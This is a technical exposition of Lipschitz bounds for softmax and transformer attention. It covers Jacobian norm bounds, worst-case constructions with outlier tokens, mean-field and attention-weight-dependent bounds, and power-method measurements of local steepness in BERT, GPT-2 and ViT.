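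For r = ∞, the norm of J is its largest row sum of absolute values. For row i, this sum is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) = 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which is at most one half. The norm for r = 1 is the largest column sum, which is the same because J is symmetric. For r between 1 and ∞, a standard inequality bounds the norm by a weighted geometric mean of these two, so it is also at most one half.

For r = 1 and r = ∞, the Jacobian's norm reaches one half whenever one key has exactly half the weight, however the others share the rest. For 1 < r < ∞, it reaches one half only when two keys have half the weight each and the others have none. The softmax never gives a key a weight of exactly zero, so with three or more keys these norms approach one half but never reach it.

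Nair also measured how close trained models come to the bound of one half by adding small random perturbations to their attention logits and recording the largest ratio of the change in attention weights to the change in logits. All ratios stayed below 0.5 in three sizes of Vision Transformer (ViT), an image model whose tokens are patches of a picture. On 100 prompts from PIQA, a test of physical common sense, the largest ratio was 0.4999 in GPT-2 and 0.4995 in Qwen3-8B.

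The theorem rules out values above one half, and these measurements show that real attention comes very close to that bound. They are maxima over every head, layer, token and prompt in the test, so one near-tie is enough to produce them. That near-tie may even be a trivial one at the second token of a prompt, which attends to only two keys, because a random perturbation is most likely to hit the steepest direction when there are few keys. The measurements don't show how steep the softmax is in a typical row of attention weights.

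Many earlier papers used a constant of 1. Nair lists nine from 2017 to 2024, and *Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks* used it in 2016. That paper applies Gershgorin's theorem, which confines the eigenvalues of a matrix to intervals around its diagonal entries. For J, the theorem gives the same expression 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), but the paper only notes that its bound cannot exceed 1. One half also appeared in print before Nair's paper, as the Euclidean bound β/2 in the appendix of *CLOOB* (2021), a paper on models that learn from images and text.

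A constant of 1 is a valid upper bound, but it is twice as large as necessary. The factor of two matters when a proof needs a product of constants to stay below 1. Nair gives the example of a zero-sum game with payoff matrix M, in which each player responds to the other through a softmax with inverse temperature β. One round of responses multiplies differences by at most (β‖M‖/2)², where ‖M‖ is the spectral norm, so repeated play converges to a single equilibrium if β‖M‖ < 2. With a constant of 1, the proof would cover only β‖M‖ < 1.

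### A bound for long sequences

Euclidean length is an awkward way to measure logit changes in a long sequence. If each of a million logits moves by 0.1, the change has length 100, so the bound of one half guarantees only that the attention weights move by at most 50, even though two sets of attention weights can never be more than √2 apart.

Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, bounds the weights by the range of the logit change instead. If the logits change from z to z′ and the weights from p to p′, then

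Σ |pᵢ − pᵢ′| ≤ ½ · range(z − z′).

For a small change u in the logits, the left side is Σ pᵢ|uᵢ − ū|, the mean absolute deviation of u under the attention weights. This is at most half the range of u, and adding up small steps extends the bound to large changes. No factor smaller than ½ works, because two logits near a tie come arbitrarily close to it.

If a million logits each move by at most 0.1, the largest and smallest changes differ by at most 0.2, so the absolute weight changes add up to at most 0.1. Total gains equal total losses, so at most 5% of the total weight moves between keys. The bound is the same for ten keys.

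The range bound also extends the two-key formula to any number of keys. Let D_K be the largest distance between any two keys, and D_V the largest distance between any two values. Suppose the keys and values stay fixed and the query moves by a distance δ. The range of the logit change is at most βD_Kδ, so the weight that moves between keys is at most βD_Kδ/4, and the output moves by at most βD_K D_V δ/4. With two keys, the slope at the tie is exactly βD_K D_V/4. Adding keys to those two can't make attention steeper in the query unless it increases the largest distance between keys or between values.

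### Bounds that depend on the weights

The bound of one half holds for all attention weights. When the weights are known, the two largest, p₁ and p₂, are enough to estimate the Jacobian's norm much more accurately.

The simplest upper bound on the norm of J is p₁. J is diag(p) minus the rank-one matrix ppᵀ, and the interlacing theorem limits how far such a subtraction can move the eigenvalues, which places the norm of J between p₂ and p₁. Nair's row sums give the upper bound 2p₁(1 − p₁), because the key with the largest weight also has the largest row sum.

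Yudin and colleagues, in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, improved both to

‖J‖ ≤ p₁(1 − p₁ + p₂).

Their proof takes an eigenvector y for the largest eigenvalue α. Its entries sum to zero because J maps constant vectors to zero. Row i of the eigenvalue equation is (pᵢ − α)yᵢ = pᵢȳ, where ȳ is the average of the entries weighted by the probabilities pᵢ. We can choose the sign of y so that ȳ ≥ 0. Since α lies between p₂ and p₁, only the first entry of y can be positive. The first row gives α = p₁(1 − ȳ/y₁). The negative entries sum to −y₁ and have weights of at most p₂, so ȳ is at least (p₁ − p₂)y₁, and the bound follows.

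The table compares the three bounds with the exact norm.

| Attention weights | Exact norm | p₁ | 2p₁(1 − p₁) | p₁(1 − p₁ + p₂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.99, 0.01 | 0.0198 | 0.99 | 0.0198 | 0.0198 |
| 100 keys with 0.01 each | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0198 | 0.01 |
| 0.5, and 100 keys with 0.005 each | 0.2525 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2525 |
| 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 0.371 | 0.665 | 0.446 | 0.386 |

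The bound p₁ is far too large when attention is peaked. Nair's bound is exact for two keys but too large when many other keys share the remaining weight. It is never more than twice the exact norm, because a u that changes only the top logit has a variance of p₁(1 − p₁). The bound from Yudin and colleagues is exact whenever all the other keys have equal weight, as in the first four rows.

Yudin and colleagues also tested the bounds on ViT-L, the large version of the Vision Transformer, using ImageNet images. Averaged over heads, layers and images, the relative error was 0.035 for their own bound, 0.85 for Nair's and 20.19 for p₁. The error of Nair's bound can be at most 1, so an average of 0.85 implies that the weight outside the top patch is usually spread over many others. The average for p₁ implies that in some rows p₁ is at least 21 times the exact norm, which requires the top patch to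 have at least 95% of the weight.

The softmax also cannot be steep in many directions at once, because the singular values of J add up to 1 − Σ pᵢ², which is less than 1. When two keys tie and the rest have almost no weight, one singular value is nearly one half and the others are nearly zero. With uniform weights on n keys, every direction except the uniform shift has singular value 1/n.

### Flat when one-hot and flat when uniform

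The norm of J is therefore small when one key has almost all the weight, because there is little left to shift. It is also small when many keys have equal weights, because each weight changes only slightly with its own logit.

When attention is peaked, the Jacobian stays small even after multiplication by β. *CLOOB* notes that if the top key has weight 1 − ε, with ε at most one half, the norm is below 2βε, and ε falls exponentially as β grows. Suppose there are 1,000 keys and the top one leads every other by 0.2 before multiplication by β = 100. The bound 2βε is then about 0.0004, while the worst case over all logits is β/2 = 50. *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* (2020) uses this in an associative memory that retrieves stored patterns with a softmax. If a pattern is well separated from the others, the Jacobian near it is exponentially small, so a single update brings a nearby query almost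 exactly to that pattern.

The claim that softmax is nearly flat under uniform attention has weaker support. *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (2026) derives an upper bound of about 2/n on the Jacobian's norm for large n, assuming that all the attention weights are then nearly equal. Long sequences don't guarantee nearly equal weights. If two tied keys outweigh all the others, the norm stays near one half at any length.

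Even truly uniform weights are insensitive only to logit changes of a given Euclidean length. When a query moves, all its logits can change at once. If half of them rise by 0.1 and half fall by 0.1, the absolute changes in uniform weights add up to about 0.1, the maximum under Ataei's bound. The output also changes if the values differ between the two halves. One-hot attention weights barely respond even to logit changes of this kind.

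In all of these cases the softmax contributes a small factor, so a large Lipschitz constant has to come from the other factors. Ataei likewise finds that attention is hard to certify because of the product of queries and keys, not the softmax. As an example, take tokens of length at most R = √512, as RMSNorm produces at width 512, and a query-key matrix A and value matrix that both have spectral norm 1. Moving only the query token by a distance of 1, with its own key and value held fixed, can change the logits by amounts that differ by up to 2R, and two values can be 2R apart. The output then changes by at most a quarter of the product of these two numbers, which is R², or 512. The quarter comes from the softmax, and the product, 2,048, comes from the token lengths. Doubling those lengths would quadruple the bound.

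## Bounds for a whole attention layer

The last example moved only a query and kept every key and value fixed. In a real layer, each token supplies a query, a key and a value, so moving one token affects its own output through all three and can also affect every other output in the sequence.

### Three routes from a token to the outputs

Let pᵢⱼ be token i's attention weight on token j, and let mᵢ = pᵢ₁x₁ + … + pᵢₙxₙ be the weighted average of the tokens. Output i is Vmᵢ, where V is the value matrix. If every token xⱼ moves by a small amount εⱼ, output i changes by V times the sum of three terms.

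| Route | Term |
|---|---|
| Value | Σⱼ pᵢⱼ εⱼ |
| Key | Σⱼ pᵢⱼ (xⱼ − mᵢ)(εⱼᵀAxᵢ) |
| Query | Σⱼ pᵢⱼ (xⱼ − mᵢ)(xⱼᵀAεᵢ) |

On the value route, the weights stay fixed and the layer averages slightly different values. On the key route, the changed keys match query i better or worse, so their weights rise or fall. On the query route, token i's query changes slightly, which shifts the logits of all the keys at once. Kim and colleagues derived this Jacobian, and Castin and colleagues wrote it in this three-part form.

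The key and query terms contain the softmax Jacobian. If the logits of query i change by u₁, …, uₙ, the attention weight pᵢⱼ changes by pᵢⱼ(uⱼ − ū), and the average of the tokens, mᵢ, moves by Σⱼ pᵢⱼ(xⱼ − mᵢ)uⱼ. The logit change uⱼ is εⱼᵀAxᵢ in the key term and xⱼᵀAεᵢ in the query term. Both expressions contain one token vector, and the sum multiplies them by xⱼ − mᵢ, so doubling the length of every token quadruples both terms if the attention weights stay the same. The value term contains no token vectors, so it doesn't change.

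The query term simplifies to CᵢAεᵢ, where Cᵢ is the covariance matrix of the tokens under the weights of query i. In one dimension, Cᵢ is their variance.

### Why there is no global constant

Kim and colleagues' proof that attention has no global Lipschitz constant depends on this variance. They place one token at zero, which makes all of its logits zero, so it attends uniformly no matter how far the other tokens spread out.

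Take three one-dimensional tokens, 0, r and −r, with A = V = 1, and differentiate the first output with respect to its own token. The value route contributes 1/3, the token's weight on itself. The key route contributes nothing, because the query is zero. The query route contributes the variance of 0, r and −r, which is 2r²/3. The derivative is therefore

(2r² + 1)/3,

which is 1 at r = 1, 67 at r = 10 and 6,667 at r = 100. It eventually exceeds any proposed constant K, so no global constant exists.

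Attention is uniform at this steep point, with a weight of 1/3 on each token, but becomes peaked a short distance away. With r = 100, moving the first token from 0 to 0.05 puts 99.3% of its weight on the token at 100 and moves the output from 0 to 99.3. The derivative drops to 68 when the first token is at 0.05, to 0.46 at 0.1, and to about 10⁻³⁹ at 1.

The argument also works for vectors. With tokens 0, ru and −ru for some direction u, the query route contributes a matrix of size (2r²/3)‖Vu‖‖Aᵀu‖. If neither V nor A is zero, this grows with r for almost every u. Adding a bias to the queries doesn't prevent this growth, because some token will usually make the biased query zero. Kim and colleagues extend the result to several heads by arguing that the layer's output is a linear combination of the heads' outputs. This extension holds only if the heads don't cancel, since two identical heads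 with opposite output matrices sum to zero for every input.

A steep point only requires a query that scores all the keys equally, so it can occur even when normalisation keeps tokens away from zero. Suppose A reads only the first coordinate and the tokens are (0, R), (R, 0) and (−R, 0), which all have length R. The first token attends uniformly, and its output changes with its first coordinate at the rate (2R² + 1)/3, as before. For RMSNorm at width 512, R² is 512 and the rate is about 342, and normalisation stops the rate from growing further.

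### The √n bound for tokens of bounded length

*Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) points out that every existing upper bound for dot-product attention restricts the inputs to a bounded set. If all tokens have length at most R, the largest absolute value a logit can have is a = ‖A‖R².

In their proof, Castin and colleagues bound each route separately. We first leave out V and consider a change to the whole sequence with Frobenius norm 1.

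- The value route contributes at most √n, which it reaches when all n outputs copy the same token and that token moves.
- The key route contributes at most a√n. One factor R comes from the query, another from the spread of the tokens around their average, and √n again from many outputs that depend on the same token.
- The query route contributes at most a. It has no factor √n because a token's query affects only that token's own output.

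Adding the three gives an upper bound of

‖V‖(√n + a√n + a).

Castin and colleagues combine the routes by adding their squares, which gives √3 ‖V‖ √(a²(n + 1) + n). Their theorem has 4n + 1 where the proof gives n + 1. Both bounds are valid, and the plain sum is never larger than either. A much looser bound by Hu and colleagues, which Luo and colleagues quote in their review, has the factor n(n + 1)‖X‖², where X is the matrix whose rows are the tokens. For 100 tokens of length R, this factor can reach about a million times R².

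The √n factor depends on the choice of norm. If we instead measure changes in both input and output by the largest change in any single token, the output changes by at most ‖V‖(1 + 2a) times as much as the input, for any sequence length.

Castin and colleagues also prove a version of the bound that is better when tokens lie close together. It replaces *a* with the largest distance between two tokens times the largest length of Axᵢ. When all n tokens are identical, the key and query routes contribute nothing, and the local Lipschitz constant is ‖V‖ for any n.

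### One outlier and n − 1 followers

Castin and colleagues prove that the growth with √n does occur. Their example has a single outlier and n − 1 identical tokens that all attend to it.

Suppose A has a negative eigenvalue −γ, with an eigenvector u of length 1. Put the outlier at Ru and the other tokens at −Ru. Each of those followers then has a logit of γR² with the outlier and −γR² with every token in its own cluster, so the outlier leads by 2γR². Its share of a follower's attention is

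p = 1/(1 + (n − 1) exp(−2γR²)).

If V is the identity, moving the outlier by a small distance moves every follower's output by at least p times that distance. There are n − 1 followers, so the local Lipschitz constant is at least p√(n − 1). The construction also works for a positive eigenvalue if the outlier is at Ru and the followers are at Ru/2, but the outlier's lead in attention score is an eighth of what it is for a negative eigenvalue of the same size.

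The magnification depends on the imbalance in cluster sizes. When the outlier moves, one token contributes to the length of the input change, but n − 1 tokens contribute to the length of the output change. If the clusters were equally large, moving one would require moving n/2 tokens, and most of the magnification would disappear.

The share p is at least one half as long as n ≤ 1 + exp(2γR²). Castin and colleagues estimated γR² at roughly 100 to 1,000 for the older pretrained language models BERT and GPT-2. Even at 100, the condition holds for up to about 10⁸⁶ tokens, so the worst case grows at least like √n at any practical sequence length. But Castin and colleagues measured slower growth on most of the text they tried.

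Changing one token can be enough to put an ordinary context into this arrangement. *Towards Understanding the Word Sensitivity of Attention Layers* (2024) studies attention with random weights and lets an adversary replace one token's vector. In a generic context, a suitable replacement draws all the attention of a constant fraction of the other tokens. The proof assumes that the vectors have at least as many entries as the context has tokens, up to logarithmic factors, so it doesn't cover long contexts in narrow models.

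The outlier example has a gap, though. For large R the followers attend to the outlier alone, the softmax goes flat, and only the value route's √(n − 1) remains. The one-dimensional example grew like R² but involved only one output. A single input can combine both kinds of growth. Let A and V be the identity and R = 10, and take these 102 tokens:

- two leading tokens at (8, 6) and (8, −6),
- 100 followers at (5, 0).

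A follower has a logit of 40 with each leading token and 25 with every other follower, so it splits its attention evenly between the two leaders. If the leaders move in opposite directions along the first axis, each at speed 1/√2, the gap between their logits changes at a rate of 5√2, or about 7.1. Because the two logits are tied, the attention weights shift at a quarter of that rate. The leaders are 12 apart, so each follower's output moves at 7.1 · 12/4, or about 21, and the combined output of 100 followers moves at √100 times that speed, or about 212. Letting the followers move as well raises this slightly, giving a local Lipschitz constant of about 215.

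Here a = 100, and the sum of the three routes gives an upper bound of 1,120, about five times the actual value. Scaling up all the tokens by a common factor preserves the tie and multiplies the key route by the square of that factor. The worst case over a ball therefore grows like R²√n once R is large enough for two leaders to outweigh all the followers.

### A bound that does not depend on length

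For fixed R, the √n bound grows without limit as the sequence gets longer, but attention's actual Lipschitz constant does not. All the logits of a query lie within a range of 2a, so by the dispersion lemma of Veličković and colleagues no attention weight can exceed exp(2a)/n. The total weight that one token receives from all n queries is therefore at most exp(2a), which limits how many outputs it can dominate.

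A mean-field description uses this. It treats a sequence as a cloud of points that each have mass 1/n, and attention as a map from one cloud to another. This works because attention without a mask ignores the order of the tokens. The 2-Wasserstein distance between two clouds is the smallest root-mean-square distance that the points have to travel to turn one cloud into the other. *A Mathematical Theory of Attention* (2020) had already taken this approach and derived Lipschitz bounds without computing Jacobians. Castin and colleagues state the bound

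‖V‖(1 + 3a) exp(2a),

which they take from calculations by Geshkovski and colleagues. It holds for every n, including the limit of infinitely many tokens.

The limit on a token's total weight also improves the sum of the three routes. Each √n in that sum can be replaced by exp(a), because √n stood for the square root of the largest total weight that one token could receive. The fourth column below uses the smaller of √n and exp(a). The table assumes ‖V‖ = 1 and n = 100.

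| a = ‖A‖R² | √n bound, with 4n + 1 | √n bound, with n + 1 | Sum of routes | Mean-field bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 | 25 | 6.4 | 30 |
| 100 | 3,500 | 1,700 | 1,100 | 2 × 10⁸⁹ |

At a = 1, the mean-field bound is slightly better than the √n bound in its published form. At a = 100, it is worse than the √n bound unless the sequence has more than 10¹⁷³ tokens.

Some exponential growth is still unavoidable if n is unrestricted. Castin and colleagues reuse the example of the outlier and its followers, with n close to exp(2γR²) so that each follower gives half its weight to the outlier. The softmax is then at its steepest for every follower, and the local constant is about (γR²/2) exp(γR²). If −γ is the eigenvalue of A with the largest possible absolute value, γR² equals a, and the local constant is roughly half the upper bound from the sum of routes. The exponent in the mean-field bound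 is twice as large as necessary.

With *a* in the hundreds, an input of this kind would need more tokens than there are atoms in the observable universe, so the theory of infinitely long sequences is of little use for real ones.

### What happens to a typical input as tokens get longer

The worst case grows like R², but a fixed input behaves differently when scaled up. An example is the one-dimensional tokens 0.01, 1 and −1, all multiplied by R, with A = V = 1. The first token is now slightly off the tie. The table shows how its output changes when the token itself moves.

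| R | 1 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derivative of the first output | 1.0 | 42 | 7.7 | 0.12 | 10⁻³⁹ |

At first the derivative grows with the variance of the tokens. By R = 20, the growing logit margin has made attention peaked, and the softmax's derivative shrinks much faster than R² grows.

The same flattening explains the large-radius result of Castin and colleagues, mentioned earlier with hard-max attention. When each query has a single largest logit, as it does for nearly every input, the key and query terms contain R² multiplied by weights that shrink exponentially, so both terms vanish as R grows. Only the value term remains, with a constant of at most ‖V‖√n.

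In the one-hot limit, each output copies exactly one token. The local constant then comes from the value route and equals ‖V‖ times the square root of the largest number of outputs that copy the same token. That factor ranges from 1, when every token attends to a different one, to √n, when all tokens attend to the same one. As Castin and colleagues note, attention in trained models is sparse but rarely one-hot in every row, so the limit simplifies a real layer.

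### Masked attention and several heads

The three terms of the derivative keep their form under the mask that text-generating models use, but the sums stop at j = i. Castin and colleagues show that the √n bound and the large-radius result still hold. The worst case also remains possible, because an outlier in first position can attract every later token.

Castin and colleagues also give the mean-field formula with the same constant for masked attention, where the constant is too small. With two tokens, A = 0 and V = 1, the first output copies token 1 and the second averages the two tokens. Moving token 1 by 1 changes the outputs by 1 and 1/2, a combined length of 1.12, which exceeds the formula's bound of 1. By Hardy's inequality, taking running averages at most doubles the Euclidean length of a sequence, and this still leads to a bound without n, ‖V‖((2 + 4a) exp(2a) + a).

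The usual bound for several heads multiplies each head's Lipschitz constant by the spectral norm of that head's block of the output matrix, then adds the results. Castin and colleagues take this bound from Kim and colleagues. It covers the case where all heads are steepest at the same input, in the same direction, and push the output the same way.

*Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* proves a bound with a similar sum, and an intermediate step of the proof gives a sharper bound. The heads write to separate coordinates before the output matrix combines them, so their joint constant is at most the square root of the sum of their squared constants. For eight heads with equal constants, that is about 2.8 times the constant of one head instead of 8 times. The output matrix then multiplies this bound by at most its spectral norm, which is 1 if the matrix is orthogonal, so in that case the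 factor stays at about 2.8.

### A bound that contains the attention weights

The bounds for tokens of radius R have to cover every input in the ball, so they ignore where attention actually falls. Yudin and colleagues bound the Jacobian at one given input by

‖V‖ (‖P‖ + 2‖X‖²‖A‖ · maxᵢ ‖Jᵢ‖).

Here P is the n-by-n matrix of attention weights, X the matrix of tokens, and Jᵢ the softmax Jacobian for query i. All norms are spectral. The value route contributes ‖P‖ to the bound. The key and query routes are each a product containing X twice, A once and the softmax Jacobians once, and multiplying the norms of these factors gives the second term. Yudin and colleagues can insert their estimate p₁(1 − p₁ + p₂) for each softmax Jacobian, so the whole bound takes little computation from the attention weights.

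The sequence length n enters the bound through ‖X‖², which depends on how the tokens are arranged. If the tokens all have length R, ‖X‖² is R² when they are orthogonal and nR² when they point the same way. The second term can therefore grow linearly in n, which is worse than √n.

Ignoring the value route, the bound is smaller than the sum of routes whenever the largest softmax Jacobian norm is below (√n + 1)R²/(2‖X‖²). Orthogonal tokens always satisfy this condition. For tokens in random directions at width 512, it holds up to roughly 200,000 tokens, even if some query is exactly at a tie. For 196 nearly parallel tokens, the largest norm must be below 0.04, so the condition fails if even one of the 196 queries is near a tie.

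Yudin and colleagues compared the bounds on ViT-L, where each layer processes 196 tokens, using 5,000 ImageNet images. Their bound was clearly tighter than the earlier ones across heads and layers. The comparison used the looser form of the √n bound, with 4n + 1. They also derived a bound without attention weights, ‖V‖√n(1 + 2a), which is tighter than that form but still larger than the sum of routes.

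### How peaked attention can be both steep and flat

The √n bound increases with a, the limit on the size of the logits. The bound of Yudin and colleagues is lower when attention is peaked, because the softmax Jacobian is then small. These results are consistent because the first bound covers every input the layer might receive, whereas the second applies to the particular input it received.

For example, in the layout with two leaders and 100 followers, suppose one leader moves from (8, −6) to (6, −6) while the weights and the other tokens stay fixed. Its logit with the followers drops from 40 to 30. The other leader's logit is now 10 higher, so that leader gets more than 99.99% of the followers' attention.

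| | Leaders tied | One leader ahead by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Local Lipschitz constant | 215 | 10 |
| Bound of Yudin and colleagues | 2,600 | 10.7 |
| Sum of routes, for R = 10 | 1,120 | 1,120 |

The sum-of-routes bound is the same for both inputs because they lie in the same ball. The bound that uses the attention weights is the larger of the two at the tie, but it is nearly exact once one leader is ahead. The remaining sensitivity then comes from the value route, where 101 outputs copy the winning leader, giving a factor of √101, or about 10.

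Scaling up the logits widens the difference between the two columns, just as raising β did with two keys.

Peaked attention shrinks the softmax term but can increase ‖P‖. Yudin and colleagues suggest that their bound partly explains the stabilising effect of attention sinks, tokens that collect a large share of attention from many others. The smaller softmax term is consistent with this, but when all queries attend to the same sink, ‖P‖ rises to √n, compared with 1 under uniform attention. A sink therefore makes the layer less sensitive to most tokens and more sensitive to the sink's value.

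### The bounds side by side

All entries are for a single head without a mask and use the Frobenius norm, with a = ‖A‖R². The lower bounds assume V is the identity.

| Result | Formula | Growth in n | Growth in R | Depends on attention weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens 0, r, −r, after Kim and colleagues | at least (2r² + 1)/3 for A = 1 | n = 3 | R² | no |
| Hu and colleagues, quoted by Luo and colleagues | at most n(n + 1)‖X‖²‖V‖(‖Q‖‖K‖ + 1) | up to n³ | R² | no |
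| Castin and colleagues, radius R | at most √3 ‖V‖ √(a²(n + 1) + n) | √n | R² | no |
| Sum of the three routes | at most ‖V‖(√n + a√n + a) | √n | R² | no |
| Castin and colleagues, one outlier | at least √(n − 1)/(1 + (n − 1) exp(−2γR²)) | √n until n ≈ exp(2γR²) | levels off | no |
| Castin and colleagues, mean-field | at most ‖V‖(1 + 3a) exp(2a) | none | exponential in R² | no |
| Castin and colleagues, large R, no ties | at most about ‖V‖√n | √n | none | only through the absence of ties |
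| Yudin and colleagues | at most ‖V‖(‖P‖ + 2‖X‖²‖A‖ maxᵢ‖Jᵢ‖) | up to n | R² for fixed weights | yes |

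## Measuring steepness at given inputs

Upper bounds on attention's Lipschitz constant have to cover inputs that a model may never receive, so researchers also measure the local Lipschitz constant at inputs from real data. This constant is the spectral norm of the Jacobian, which is hard to compute because the Jacobian is so large. For 100 tokens of width 768, an attention layer takes in 76,800 numbers and outputs as many, so its Jacobian has 5.9 billion entries and takes up about 24 gigabytes in single precision.

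### The power method

The power method finds the spectral norm of a Jacobian J without constructing J. It needs only two operations, and automatic differentiation software provides both. A Jacobian-vector product takes an input direction u and returns Ju, the rate at which the output changes as the input moves along u. For attention, Ju is the sum of the value, key and query terms. A vector-Jacobian product takes an output direction w and returns Jᵀw, which is what backpropagation computes during training. Each product takes a small multiple of the computation needed to run the layer once.

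1. Pick a random input direction u and scale it to length 1.
2. Compute Ju with a Jacobian-vector product. Its length is the current estimate of the spectral norm.
3. Compute Jᵀ(Ju) with a vector-Jacobian product.
4. Scale the result to length 1, call it u, and return to step 2 until the estimate stops rising.

For example, let J have the rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), and start from u = (1, 0). Then Ju is (3, 4), whose length, 5, is the first estimate. Multiplying (3, 4) by Jᵀ gives (25, 20), and rescaling that to length 1 gives the next u, (0.781, 0.625). In the second round, Ju is (2.34, 6.25) and the estimate is 6.67. The true value is √45, or about 6.71, and a third round matches it to three digits.

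The method works because multiplying by J and then by Jᵀ enlarges a vector most along the direction that J stretches most. In the example, J stretches the direction (1, 1) by a factor of √45 and the direction (1, −1) by √5. The starting vector contains equal amounts of both. Each round multiplies the (1, 1) part by 45 and the (1, −1) part by 5, so the ratio of the first to the second grows by a factor of nine.

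In a real layer, many singular values may lie close to the largest one. The direction then converges slowly, but the estimate loses little accuracy because the layer stretches all the leading directions by similar amounts. With 76,800 dimensions and a typical random start, 50 rounds bring the estimate to within about 4% of the true value, even for the worst possible set of singular values. This takes 100 products, compared with 76,800 to build the Jacobian column by column.

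Castin and colleagues use this method but track the squared length of Ju, which rises from 25 to 44.5 in the example and approaches 45. Their main text correctly gives the limit as the square of the norm, but the appendix gives it as the norm itself, so anyone who follows the appendix has to take a square root at the end to get the norm.

### What a measured value means

Each estimate is the factor by which a particular vector of length 1 is stretched, so apart from rounding errors it can't exceed the spectral norm. Stopping early gives a value that is too low, and an unlucky start can too. In the example, starting at a multiple of (1, −1) gives 2.24 in every round, but a random start has probability zero of lying in that direction.

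Even a fully converged value describes only one input. In the layout with two tied leaders and 100 followers, moving one leader by a distance of 2 lowered the local constant from 215 to 10. The largest value in a dataset is a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant over any convex set that contains the data, but it may be far below that constant. It is still informative about typical inputs, because if 500 independent inputs all stay below some value, then with 95% confidence fewer than about 0.6% of inputs from the same source exceed it.

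The power method also works on weight matrices, where the result doesn't depend on the input. *Rank-Aware Spectral Bounds on Attention Logits for Stable Low-Precision Training* (2026) applies it to the product of the query and key matrices, which limits how large the logits can get. In Llama-2-70B this product would have 67 million entries per layer, so the method multiplies by the two matrices in turn without forming it. The weights change slowly during training, so one round per forward pass, starting from the previous vectors, is enough to keep the estimate current.

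The paper argues that if the true norm suddenly grows by some factor, the estimate is too low by at most that factor until the next update. This is true if the old estimate was exact, but the next update can make the error larger. Suppose a matrix stretches two perpendicular directions by 2 and 1, then changes to stretch them by 1 and 4. The norm has doubled, but an update that runs one round from the old leading direction returns 1, a quarter of the true value. An estimate that approaches the norm from below therefore needs a safety margin, or several more rounds, before it can be used as an upper bound.

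### Finite differences

A simpler approach is to change the input slightly, run the layer again and divide the change in the output by the change in the input. This needs no derivatives, but the result depends heavily on the direction and size of the input change.

A random direction usually misses the steep one. Suppose a Jacobian on 76,800 dimensions has one singular value of 215 and all the others equal 1. It typically stretches a small change in a random direction by a factor of 1.3, and the best of 1,000 random directions by about 2.8. The power method finds 215 in a few rounds, because each round improves on the previous round's direction.

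The size of the step matters as well. In the two-key example with β = 100, the slope at the tie is 25. Finite differences that start at the tie give these values:

| Step in the gap | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated slope | 0.5 | 5.0 | 23.1 | 25.0 |

In a finite-difference estimate, large steps leave the steep region and average over the flat part beyond it, while very small steps make the estimate sensitive to rounding. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in large models, neighbouring numbers between 0.5 and 1 are 0.0039 apart. If the two attention values are 0 and 1 and the output is stored in this format, a step of 0.0001 gives an estimate of 39, and a step half that size gives zero. Rounding affects Jacobian-vector products much less because they don't subtract two nearly equal outputs, although their arithmetic is still rounded.

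A large step can reveal steepness that the Jacobian at the starting point misses. At a gap of 0.2, the slope is only 2 × 10⁻⁷. Moving the gap to −0.2 changes the output by almost 1 over a distance of 0.4, so the slope must reach at least about 2.5 somewhere in between.

### Searching for steep inputs

To approach the worst case, one can adjust the input by gradient ascent to maximise the local constant. Luo and colleagues do this for activation functions, using automatic differentiation and the Adam optimiser, to check their proofs for the sigmoid and the softmax. The search gives only a lower bound on the worst case, but when this is close to a proven upper bound, the true value must lie in the small gap between them.

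Attention layers are harder. Castin and colleagues tried gradient ascent on the local Lipschitz constant and got poor results, which they attribute to a highly nonconvex landscape with many separate peaks and valleys.

Flat regions add to the problem, as the two-key example shows. Suppose β = 100 and the search adjusts the gap with a step size of 0.01. From a gap of 0.2, the first step is about 0.0000002, because the slope barely changes there. From a gap of 0.05, the first step is 0.66, which takes the search past the tie and into the flat region on the other side. No single step size works well at both gaps. Adam largely avoids the tiny steps because it rescales them by the recent size of the gradient. With many tokens, however, each pair of leading keys can have its own ridge, and a local search climbs whichever one is nearby.

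ReLU networks pose a further obstacle because their slope is constant on each linear piece. For the narrow bump built from three ReLUs, the slope is 0 or ±1,000, so the gradient of the slope is zero wherever it exists and a gradient-based search never moves. Knowing where steep inputs should lie is often more useful than a better optimiser, and Castin and colleagues ended up constructing their steep inputs from the theory.

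### Text and constructed inputs in BERT and GPT-2

Castin and colleagues measured the steepness of whole multi-head attention layers in BERT and GPT-2. Both models have 12 layers with 12 heads each and a width of 768. They ran pretrained BERT without a mask and also as a decoder, with a mask. They tested GPT-2 with both pretrained and random weights.

The experiment used text from *Alice in Wonderland* and AG_NEWS, a collection of news articles. It took ten non-overlapping sequences of every even length from 2 to 100 tokens, 500 in all. The model processed each sequence, and the power method was applied at the vectors that entered the chosen attention layer. Except at the first layer, these vectors had just passed through LayerNorm.

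The reported results are for layer 0 of BERT without a mask, layer 6 of BERT as a decoder, and layer 6 of GPT-2 with random weights. In all three, the local Lipschitz constant on text grew roughly like n^(1/4), where n is the sequence length. From 2 to 100 tokens, this rate gives an increase by a factor of about 2.7, compared with 7.1 for the worst-case rate of √n. If attention were one-hot, n^(1/4) growth would mean that the largest number of outputs copying any one token grows like √n instead of n. The longest sequences had only 100 tokens, so the experiment doesn't establish the rate for contexts of thousands of tokens.

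To test the worst case, Castin and colleagues picked one attention head and placed one outlier token and n − 1 identical tokens along an eigenvector of its query-key matrix, as in their lower bound. The local Lipschitz constant grew like √n in all three layers. For the two BERT layers, they set the token radius to 15.5 and 21.5, close to the average norm of token vectors on text. Steep inputs therefore don't require unusually large token vectors, but each of these inputs was built for a single layer and may not arise from any actual text.

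The result for the random GPT-2 is less relevant to real inputs. Castin and colleagues had to use a radius of 100 there, because smaller values gave slower growth. Tokens from text had an average length of 27.7, because an untrained LayerNorm, with gains of 1 and biases of 0, gives every token a length of √768. The attention layer after it can therefore never receive a token of length 100. Raising the length from 27.7 to 100 multiplies the logits by 13, which makes up for the untrained model's small query-key matrices, so the followers attend mostly to the outlier.

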